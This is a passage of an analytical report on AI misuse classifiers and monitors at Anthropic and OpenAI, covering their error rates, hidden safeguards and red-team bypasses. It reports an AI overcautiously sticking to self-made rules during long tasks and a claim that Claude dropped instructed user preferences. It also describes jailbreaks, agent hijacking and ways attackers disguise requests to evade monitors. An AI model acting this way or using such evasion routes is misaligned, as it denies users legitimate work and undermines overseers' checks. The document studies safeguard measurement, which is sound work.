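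p > c / (c + H)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests close to that cut-off are harmless. Fallbacks strengthen the argument for a broad filter because the user still gets an answer. If they make a false alarm only a fifth as bad, the cut-off drops to about 0.02%. Anthropic publishes no such numbers, but its argument has this form.

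The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because someone who slips slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

A developer can widen the margin by lowering the classifier's threshold or by writing broader rules. Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter by rewriting its rules, so at least part of the original margin probably came from the rules. A classifier that blocked a school biology question may therefore have been following its policy correctly, as with the harmless cipher puzzle, although Anthropic calls such blocks false positives.

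### Complaints and an outside test

The restrictions angered some developers and users as soon as the model came out, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on 10 June. Anthropic had expected the restrictions to frustrate legitimate biology users. The uses it promised to unblock in August included interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, studying biology and supporting healthcare professionals in clinical tasks.

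A small self-published study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how often the filter blocked harmless questions. It took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and sent them to Fable 5 one at a time through Claude Code. The prompt asked for only the letter of the right answer. In this set-up, each block produced an error message, and a script counted the errors.

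| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, so neither the prompts nor the script caused the blocks.

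With 120 questions, the Wilson interval for the overall block rate is 28% to 45%. The rates for individual subjects are much less certain. The study highlights that Fable blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable blocked none of the computer security questions, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%. Exam questions about security concepts also don't resemble the coding work that the cyber classifier mostly screens.

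The 36% also depends on the choice of subjects. All the blocks were in four of the eight subjects, where Fable blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. If the study had added eight more subjects like philosophy, the same classifier would have blocked 18% of the questions.

This is why the study's 36% and Anthropic's figure of under 5% can both be right. If 3% of real sessions consisted of one question about biology, chemistry or medicine, and Fable blocked 72% of those, only about 2.2% of all sessions would include a fallback for this reason. The total could stay under 5% even with fallbacks for cyber and distillation added. A medical student who asked only such biology, chemistry or medicine questions would still see a fallback in most sessions. Neither figure gives the rate for a biologist, because the 36% comes from an exam with a chosen mix of subjects and the figure of under 5% describes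 the average user.

Anthropic can also change a live classifier without telling users or changing the model. When the journalist at Understanding AI repeated the protein question a day later, Fable answered it normally. The study describes its figures as a snapshot for the same reason. It lists its questions and scripts as available for reuse, so another tester could repeat the study after each update. This would be more informative than a larger test run only once.

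### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against helping people build advanced AI models, and this one did not tell users when it was triggered. It targeted work on training large language models from scratch, spreading that training over many machines and designing AI chips. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card, its technical report on the model, but not in the launch announcement, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out. When the safeguard detected such work, it made Fable's answers less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or adjusting a small part of the model.

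Anthropic wanted to keep the option of slowing AI development and to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. It explained the secrecy in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, saying that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and work around, so it can be targeted much more narrowly. If attackers can see every block, they can adjust their requests until they get through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests to compensate.

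The argument has some merit, but secrecy that hinders attackers also prevents honest users from finding mistakes. A researcher who received poor code could not tell whether Fable had failed or the safeguard had interfered. Critics also worried that academics could no longer trust their benchmark results. Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a change Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company apologised for making the wrong trade-off. According to a post reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026), flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

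According to Willison (2026), the system card estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests.

Outsiders had no practical way to check the estimate. Testers can count visible fallbacks because each one displays a notice, but to detect a hidden safeguard they have to compare the quality of answers with and without it. If the safeguard reduced Fable's success rate on a programming task from 60% to 50%, showing this reliably would take about 385 attempts with the safeguard and another 385 without it, and the public had no version without it. Testing random requests would be impractical because only about three in 10,000 would be affected.

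The safeguard returned to the news in late November 2026, when developers claimed that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) collects the claims and a reply from Edwin Arbus of Anthropic. Arbus confirmed that hidden safeguards had run for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. He attributed the recent problems instead to what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks.

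The best-documented complaint doesn't fit the June safeguard. Keeper, a dating company, found that Claude had dropped members' stated preferences about skin tone, against instructions. This happened in October, the code change listed Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, and the work was unrelated to training language models. Keeper's founder had also asked a rival model to look for sabotage by Claude, which made a positive finding more likely.

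El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* describes the June safeguard as an error that Anthropic quickly fixed. This is misleading because the system card shows that Anthropic designed it that way. El Observador's account of the safeguard comes from Arbus and Freedom Bunker's 0.03% estimate comes from the system card, so both reports rely on Anthropic. Neither cites an independent measurement. El Observador adds that Anthropic did limit Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research, although Arbus said this doesn't silently sabotage work. If Anthropic trained that limit into the model, users again receive no notices that they could count.

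Some critics asked for independent tests. A fair test would give each model the same tasks and starting code, repeat each task several times, and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. According to Arbus, one widely shared comparison failed this standard because the rival model had started from Claude's work.

### The Amazon report and the July classifier

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls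 on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its view, the researchers had bypassed the filter only for requests in or near its safety margin.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats this figure. It measures recall only on attempts that use this technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it tested. If it tested 200 attempts and one succeeded, the true block rate could be as low as 97.2%. A classifier trained to stop one technique should do well on it, but protection against altered versions is usually weaker, as Peng and colleagues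 found in their work on rapid retraining.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Even a small increase matters because so many people use Claude for programming. If 500,000 out of a million requests concern code, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate adds 500 false alarms.

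By Anthropic's account, it accepted more false alarms to block behaviour it considered low-risk. This may still have been a reasonable trade-off for getting the model back to its users. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions of the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. But the 99% figure is not evidence that the new classifier prevented much harm.

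Some users thought Fable had become less capable during its absence. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking group reran its tests in July and found that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Relabelling through new rules

In August Anthropic turned to biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the process in four steps.

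1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the permitted uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic developed new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve good or bad ends.

Because the rules determine the labels, changing one rule can change the labels of thousands of examples. Suppose the old constitution blocked all questions about blood tests and the new one allows patients to ask what their results mean. Every synthetic question in which a patient asks this now gets the label "allowed", without anyone rereading the old examples.

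The method is fast, but a badly worded rule makes it repeat the same mistakes consistently. For example, the new rules are meant to allow more clinical questions, but *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that toxicology remains off limits. A doctor's question about treating an overdose is both clinical and toxicological. Anthropic could test whether the rules handle such cases sensibly by having doctors label real questions before seeing the classifier's verdicts. Its announcement mentions expert feedback on the changes but no test of this kind.

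Anthropic reported that, in its own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. That reduction is relative to the number of biology fallbacks before the update, so about 1,500 of every 10,000 would remain. The share of biology questions that still trigger a fallback in Fable depends on the share that did at launch. If 95% did at launch, about 14% still would after the update.

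The 85% figure, like a refusal rate, does not measure the miss rate. Anthropic's statement that the new classifier "generally" triggers on harmful content does not include a rate.

Rerunning the outside study could roughly check the claim. If the 85% reduction applied equally to the study's exam questions, only six or seven of the 43 blocks would remain, a drop large enough to detect even with 120 questions. The rerun would not measure how often the filter misses harmful requests, because all the questions are harmless.

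The update also made the remaining false alarms less disruptive, because flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. Fable still redirects questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Better discrimination or a more permissive policy

Anthropic announced the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Its cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, partly because Anthropic now lets people use it to search for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 still blocks requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

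The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 bring improved coding and research capabilities* reports that Claude Code users see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's safeguards. But interventions include correct blocks as well as false alarms, and some of the earlier ones were correct under the old rules, so false alarms did not necessarily fall by 60%.

| Request | Old blocks | New blocks |
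|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | 100 | 100 |
| Searching for vulnerabilities | 300 | 0 |
| Ordinary coding | 600 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

The same change reduces interventions by 60% and false positives by either 50% or 67%, depending on which rules define a false positive. Half of the reduction in interventions comes from permitting vulnerability searches. Under the old rules, only the ordinary coding requests count as false positives, and these fall by 50%. Under the new rules, the blocked vulnerability searches count too, so false positives fall from 900 to 300, or by 67%.

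To separate the causes, Anthropic could run both classifiers on the same requests and label each request under both sets of rules. A drop in blocks among requests whose label changed reflects the new policy. A drop among the rest could mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or only that Anthropic has raised the threshold. The number of blocked exploit requests would help to show which. If it stayed at 100, the classifier has become better at telling them apart, but if it fell to 70, the classifier may just be blocking less of everything.

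What counts as a miss can change greatly within months. In June, Fable identified vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers, which counted as a bypass and contributed to a suspension of nearly three weeks. Less than three months later, Anthropic was letting users look for vulnerabilities in source code. That may be a sensible policy, since defenders need to find weaknesses before they can fix them.

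The baseline for the 60% cut is also unclear. The July classifier had increased false alarms in coding, and the published comparison is with "Fable 5's safeguards", which could mean those of June or July. If the July change doubled the number of interventions, a 60% cut from the July level would leave 80% of the June level.

### When the weaker model answers

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so differences between their scores can show how much Fable's safeguards lower its performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. paddo notes that the tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity.

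Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the two results are independent, the 5.1-point gap is only about 1.8 standard errors, so the scores alone don't rule out chance. Counting the tasks on which the safeguards intervened would be a more direct measure and would also show how often the fallback model solved the task anyway.

Fallbacks also complicate security tests. In one test, an attacker tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, and the classifiers sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 answered directly, which would put its failure rate below about 0.1% by the rule of three. All the successful attacks occurred when the fallback model answered.

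Fable's classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous, so the 2,826 were probably easier to handle than those removed, and their results don't show that Fable itself is nearly unbreakable. In another test, on operating a computer, eight of the 29 successful attacks worked against the model the tester had asked for.

A correct flag therefore doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaves slightly worse on alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. Recall measures only the share of dangerous requests the classifier caught, so the developer also has to read the fallback model's answers to measure the remaining harm.

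### Fable 5.2 and the missing miss rates

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If Fable 5.1 had no other kinds of block, cyber blocks made up roughly three-quarters of its total.

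The successive reductions don't count the same things, so multiplying them doesn't reliably show how much blocking fell between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The calculation would give 84% fewer cyber blocks and 91% fewer biology blocks.

| Announced | Reduction | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 85% | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products | Fable 5 before the update |
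| September | 60% | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Fable 5 |
| September | 85% | False positives on harmless medical questions | Fable 5's original safeguards |
| November | 60% | Cyber blocks in claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork | Fable 5.1 |
| November | 40% | Biology blocks in the same three products | Fable 5.1 |

The two 85% figures probably describe the same drop in biology false positives, rather than two successive drops. The September figure, reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*, is measured against Fable 5's original safeguards.

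Changes in who uses Fable can also reduce the number of blocks. Anthropic has expanded the programmes that give approved security and life-science organisations access to Mythos. As those users leave Fable, its classifiers will receive fewer borderline requests and block less, even if the classifiers themselves don't change. A comparison avoids this problem if both versions of the classifiers process the same traffic, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether they did.

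There is less evidence on misses, and it comes mostly from failed attacks. Before the June launch, an external bounty on the cyber classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful one-message cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, but Anthropic doesn't report how many requests the partner tried.

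For Fable 5.1, paddo reports that Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and sent 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from the model alone, but obtained four with help from a second model. By the rule of three, the result for Fable alone suggests that testers of similar skill would succeed less than once per 25 hours. This helps estimate the effort an attacker needs, but it isn't a miss rate, because the 6,500 requests were steps in a few long attempts rather than independent samples of harmful traffic.

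Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. It could support this claim by running both versions on the same harmful requests and publishing their recall figures alongside the reduction in blocks. Anthropic moved the boundary furthest in biology, but it has published no biology recall figure for either the launch classifier or the August one.

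## OpenAI's biology and cyber monitors

OpenAI has published recall and precision for the monitors that screen its models for biological and cyber misuse, which Anthropic has not done for Fable 5's biology filter. OpenAI's figures come from tests before launch, and the most important ones were measured on examples chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how the monitors perform on live traffic.

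### From topic to verdict

OpenAI introduced its biology monitor in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for users. The monitoring process covers all of the agent's traffic, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

1. A fast classifier checks whether a text is about biology. It reads the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.
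2. If the text is about biology, a slower reasoning model decides which category of a written policy it falls into, if any.
3. The system blocks texts in the forbidden categories.
4. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, examine accounts that may have broken the rules. They can ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

The policy forbids help with weaponization, such as evading the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. It also restricts high-risk dual-use help, meaning practical assistance with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent. A vaccine researcher may also need such assistance. The policy allows general scientific explanations.

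The first stage of OpenAI's system only identifies the topic of an exchange, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's estimates whether the exchange is harmful. Almost anyone can tell whether a text is about biology, so labels for OpenAI's first stage are much easier to produce, and only the second stage needs labels from experts.

OpenAI launched a similar monitor for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the system can send risky traffic to a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable. A month later, OpenAI extended the cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

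The version for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can also interrupt an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activations and pause the text being sent to the user if they detect signs of harm. A separate check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue, so a false alarm at the first step causes only a short delay. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases.

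### The published error rates

| Model | Stage | Recall | Precision | Test set | Labels | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Biology topic | 96.0% | 73.7% | Texts representing production traffic | Synthetic | Before launch |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology reasoning | 83.8% | 64.7% | Earlier misses and borderline cases | Biology experts | Before launch |
| GPT-5 | Both biology stages | As above | As above | As above | As above | No new test |
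| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber topic | Over 90% | Not given | Texts representing production traffic | Synthetic | Before launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber reasoning, user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | Earlier misses and borderline cases | Cybersecurity experts | Before launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber reasoning, model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | Earlier misses and borderline cases | Cybersecurity experts | Before launch |

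The recall of the topic classifiers depends partly on their thresholds, which OpenAI set to catch at least 95% of biology texts and at least 90% of cybersecurity texts. About a quarter of the texts that the biology classifier passes to the reasoning model are unrelated to biology. These mostly just add computation, because the reasoning model still has to judge each text.

Precision matters more at the second stage, where a flag can block an answer. In the cyber test, about three of every four flagged answers were acceptable under the policy. OpenAI says that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous requests and that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses.

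OpenAI doesn't give false positive rates for the reasoning monitors or say how many test items were harmful. If h is the harmful share, the false positive rate follows from the published figures:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h)

On the model's answers in the cyber test, the false positive rate would be 31% if 10% of the items were harmful, but 2.8% if 1% were. At most 26% of the items could have been harmful, since a higher share would imply a false positive rate above 100%. The drop in precision from biology to cyber may therefore reflect a smaller share of harmful items in the cyber test rather than a worse monitor.

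Measured recall also depends on the test sets, which are harder than most harmful requests because they include jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor missed. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, calls the biology monitor moderately robust based on its 84% recall, and adds that sophisticated users may well get past it more often. The 84% probably understates recall on clumsy requests and overstates it on new attacks designed to beat the current version.

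The cards also list "system reliability" above 99.9% next to recall and precision. This presumably means that the monitor runs when it should. It can't mean the share of correct verdicts, which is far lower according to the other columns.

### Two stages in sequence

As in the Safety Reasoner example, the combined recall is the product of the two stages' figures. For biology,

0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, or about 80%

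For cyber, the same calculation gives at least 70% for user prompts and 80% for the model's answers. It assumes that the reasoning monitor catches the same share of the harmful texts it receives as it did in its own test.

The assumption could fail if both stages tend to miss the same texts, but this makes little difference for biology. The combined recall is 83.8% if the reasoning monitor would also have missed everything the topic classifier missed, and 79.8% if it would have caught all of it.

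A more serious problem is that the two recall figures cover different sets of texts. The topic classifier recognises 96% of all biology texts, but most of these are presumably ordinary questions that people have no reason to disguise. An attacker might use code words or present a virus as a computer science problem. If the classifier recognised only 70% of such disguised requests, combined recall would fall to 59%.

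However, the system checks each exchange several times, and an answer with laboratory instructions is harder to disguise than the question. The cyber monitor would catch 97.5% of the harmful exchanges that reached it if its misses on prompts and answers were independent, but only 88.8% if it missed the same exchanges both times.

The main model's refusals add protection. ChatGPT agent gave a safe response to 87.9% of difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. If the monitors caught 80% of the remaining harmful answers, harmful answers would get through for about 2.4% of the prompts. But the prompts that get past the model's refusals may also be the most likely to get past the monitors. OpenAI now trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

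For Astra, OpenAI measured the two stages together, so readers don't need to multiply separate figures to get a combined one. It also changed the test set, which now includes borderline cases from production traffic, synthetic examples, and conversations that its investigators want the system to catch. Biology and cybersecurity experts validated the examples, along with OpenAI employees. Updating the test set lets OpenAI use what it learns after one launch in the test for the next, but a change in the score between models may come from the new examples.

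### What testers got past the monitors

OpenAI used the same biology monitors for GPT-5 in August 2025. It reprinted the ChatGPT agent results in the model's system card without testing the monitors again, although GPT-5 was also available to outside developers, whose traffic may have been quite different. The *GPT-5-Codex system card* describes extending these biology safeguards to a programming model.

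In a public red-teaming campaign on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get weapons information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six kinds and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out to be grading errors. If the 58 were independent, recall on such attacks would be at least 94%. But jailbreaks of the same kind resemble each other, so the test is closer to six successes out of six, which is compatible with a recall as low as 61%.

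OpenAI tested the cyber monitor much harder. In one campaign, testers looked for content that the reasoning monitor should have blocked but hadn't. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports, of which 132 were real misses. A report counted only if two expert labellers agreed that the content broke the policy.

The 132 misses don't give a miss rate, because OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful attempts the monitor caught. The misses can serve as new test cases, which two experts have checked. The experts upheld fewer than half of the reports, which suggests even skilled testers found the boundary hard to judge. OpenAI also changed the policy after the tests, so some of the labels may no longer be correct.

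In a second campaign, testers looked for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones in 1,375 hours, or one per 229 hours. OpenAI notes that skilled groups were faster. The UK's AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours, with special access to a model whose monitor was switched on. Given up to 200 tries per request, this jailbreak got forbidden answers to 77.8% of the requests in a set that OpenAI supplied. If all the requests were equally difficult, each try would succeed about 0.75% of the time, and an attacker would need 133 tries on average. OpenAI's account-level checks are meant to flag someone who fails that often.

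OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed to be more robust, but that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch. It argued that the monitor is only one of several safeguards.

### Rerouted requests and interrupted work

After GPT-5.3-Codex launched, its monitors rerouted requests that looked suspicious to the older GPT-5.2. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for developers, predicts that this will affect "a very small portion of traffic" and says OpenAI will improve the policies, classifiers and notices. The page gives no figure for that portion, either for all users or for those who work in security.

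*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post on the command-line version of Codex, describes a notice that tells users when their request has gone to GPT-5.2. Users can then report a mistake with a feedback command. These reports are useful examples of false positives but, like other complaints, don't give a false positive rate.

Before launching Astra, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Longer agent tasks have more steps that could trigger a false alarm, as do long Claude Code sessions.

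OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants and planned to recalibrate. But neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, gives a count of interrupted tasks or an error rate for the misuse monitors. Neither describes a corrected threshold or an appeals procedure.

An outside test gives some idea of the trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on before release.

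| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra refused more of the harmful requests, but its false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. If 1% of biology requests were harmful, the precision of refusals would fall from 40% to 15%. The figures include the model's own refusals as well as blocks, so they don't measure the monitors alone. SecureBio also counted vague answers as refusals.

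Astra has a second monitor that looks for actions the user didn't authorise, such as deleting files or transferring private data. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the agent's actions and resume. Decisions about whether to resume could be valuable labels, because users usually know best what they meant to allow. They wouldn't work as labels for the misuse monitors, since someone trying to write malware would also choose to resume. Even for unauthorised actions, OpenAI would have to account for users who click through without reading, as many did in Anthropic's test of permission requests.

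### Access for verified professionals

OpenAI handles many false alarms by changing what individual users are allowed to do. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users could use the model's full cyber abilities by default, but those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep that access. The programme covers penetration testing, malware analysis and similar work. A separate programme gives vetted life-science organisations access to dual-use help with biology.

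Astra began with tighter restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access level for defenders.

OpenAI measured how this access affects performance on defensive tasks. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a vulnerability, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks on a company's own systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The model is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the safeguards.

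When the standard safeguards block this work, they are mostly correctly applying OpenAI's policy, which restricts this kind of help for ordinary users. But blocking the same request from a security tester whom OpenAI has verified would be a false positive. A label for such a request therefore has to record the user's level of access as well as the text.

### Account reviews as a source of labels

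Reviewers who look at an account's history can often judge cases that are unclear from a single message. A request for code that exploits a vulnerability might come from someone testing their own company's software or from someone who has spent the past week scanning a hospital's network. Reviewers can also detect projects that a user has split into harmless-looking steps.

OpenAI tested its review process during the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent by sending it two days of the testers' traffic. The process queued every tester active on those days for human review, and staff banned their accounts. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were. Even if there were 16, the number of experts in one of its red-teaming campaigns, the process could miss nearly a fifth of people who behave the same way. The traffic also came entirely from people trying to misuse the model, so the test couldn't show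 how often reviewers ban harmless users.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI adds up risk over time through a system of strikes and refers some accounts to experts. It doesn't publish the number of strikes that leads to a review. Suppose it is three in a month, and compare a security professional with an attacker who has a good jailbreak:

| | Requests per month | Chance of a flag per request | Chance of three or more flags |
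|---|---|---|---|
| Security professional, all harmless | 200 | 1% | 32% |
| Attacker with a good jailbreak | 20 | 5% | 7.5% |

The professional is about four times as likely as the attacker to reach the reviewers, even though each of the attacker's requests is five times as likely to trigger a flag. Good reviewers would clear the professional, and OpenAI could use their verdict to correct the monitor's false alarms, but the reviewers would probably never see the attacker. Labels from account reviews therefore have the same gap as labels from flagged messages, because they cover only people the monitors already suspect.

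OpenAI's response to suspicious accounts can widen this gap. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and OpenAI monitors those accounts more closely. If OpenAI classifies a harmless user as high-risk, the stricter settings will probably produce more flags, which may look like further evidence against the user. Reviewers could reduce this effect by running the account's messages through the standard monitor before judging the account.

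A verdict on an account is also a poor label for individual messages. Someone banned for writing malware may have sent hundreds of ordinary programming questions, and labelling all of them harmful would train the monitor to block such questions. When many people share one account, one person's behaviour can also count against everyone else. To prevent this, developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users.

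The access programmes could supply better labels for false alarms. When OpenAI verifies a security professional, its staff could check which of that person's earlier flagged requests concerned authorised work. This would cover only people who apply, and a verified person can still misuse the model or lose control of their account. To find misuse the monitors missed, reviewers would also need to examine accounts with few or no flags, some chosen at random and some for other warning signs, such as payment details shared with a banned account.

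## What laws and company frameworks require to be measured

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose which error rates to publish. Company policies and laws on frontier models generally require developers to assess whether their safeguards work, without specifying which error rate to measure. The EU's law on online platforms does require an error rate, but companies can calculate it in several ways.

### Stating the evidence in advance

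Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary policy. The version in force when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), set seven criteria for safeguards against weapons misuse. The monitoring criterion required Anthropic to state in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within an acceptable level of risk, and to review the system's performance regularly.

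Stating in advance what evidence would count as failure makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If a developer writes in January that its offline monitors should find no more than 20 breaches a month, then 35 breaches in June is a failure. Without that limit, the developer could say it found 35 only because its monitors had improved.

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic applied the criterion by listing seven things to watch:

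- changes in the threat
- lasting changes in the safeguards
- differences in how well they work across products
- public availability of universal jailbreaks
- weaknesses in access controls
- gaps in what the classifiers cover
- whether the bounty pays enough to compete with the black market

Anthropic promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, and before releasing a significantly different model or a new form of access such as fine-tuning. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its case, the executive responsible for the policy would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

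None of the seven items includes a number. Anthropic argued that it couldn't set a precise target because nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. That is a good reason not to quantify the risk of an attack, but a weaker reason not to set a limit on the classifiers' failures. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised to act automatically if public jailbreaks were available on more than one day in every five to ten, the rate it expected. Instead, it said it would probably notice if jailbreaks were far more common and could then consider more burdensome fixes.

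### Eleven months without classifiers

The list also did not prevent a large gap in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a disclosure Anthropic made in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

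Anthropic had planned to check which safeguards were running on each product, but its February 2026 risk assessment hadn't considered the feedback platforms. An average of about 12 million exchanges a month went unscored, so comparing the number the models handled with the number the classifiers scored should have revealed the gap, as long as the first number came from the servers and not from a list of known products.

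Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for misuse in everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teaming. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 transcripts is compatible with a misuse rate of about 10%. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and that person's questions would have looked like part of the work. The published account doesn't report Sonnet 5's recall on this task.

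### Risk Reports replace the criterion

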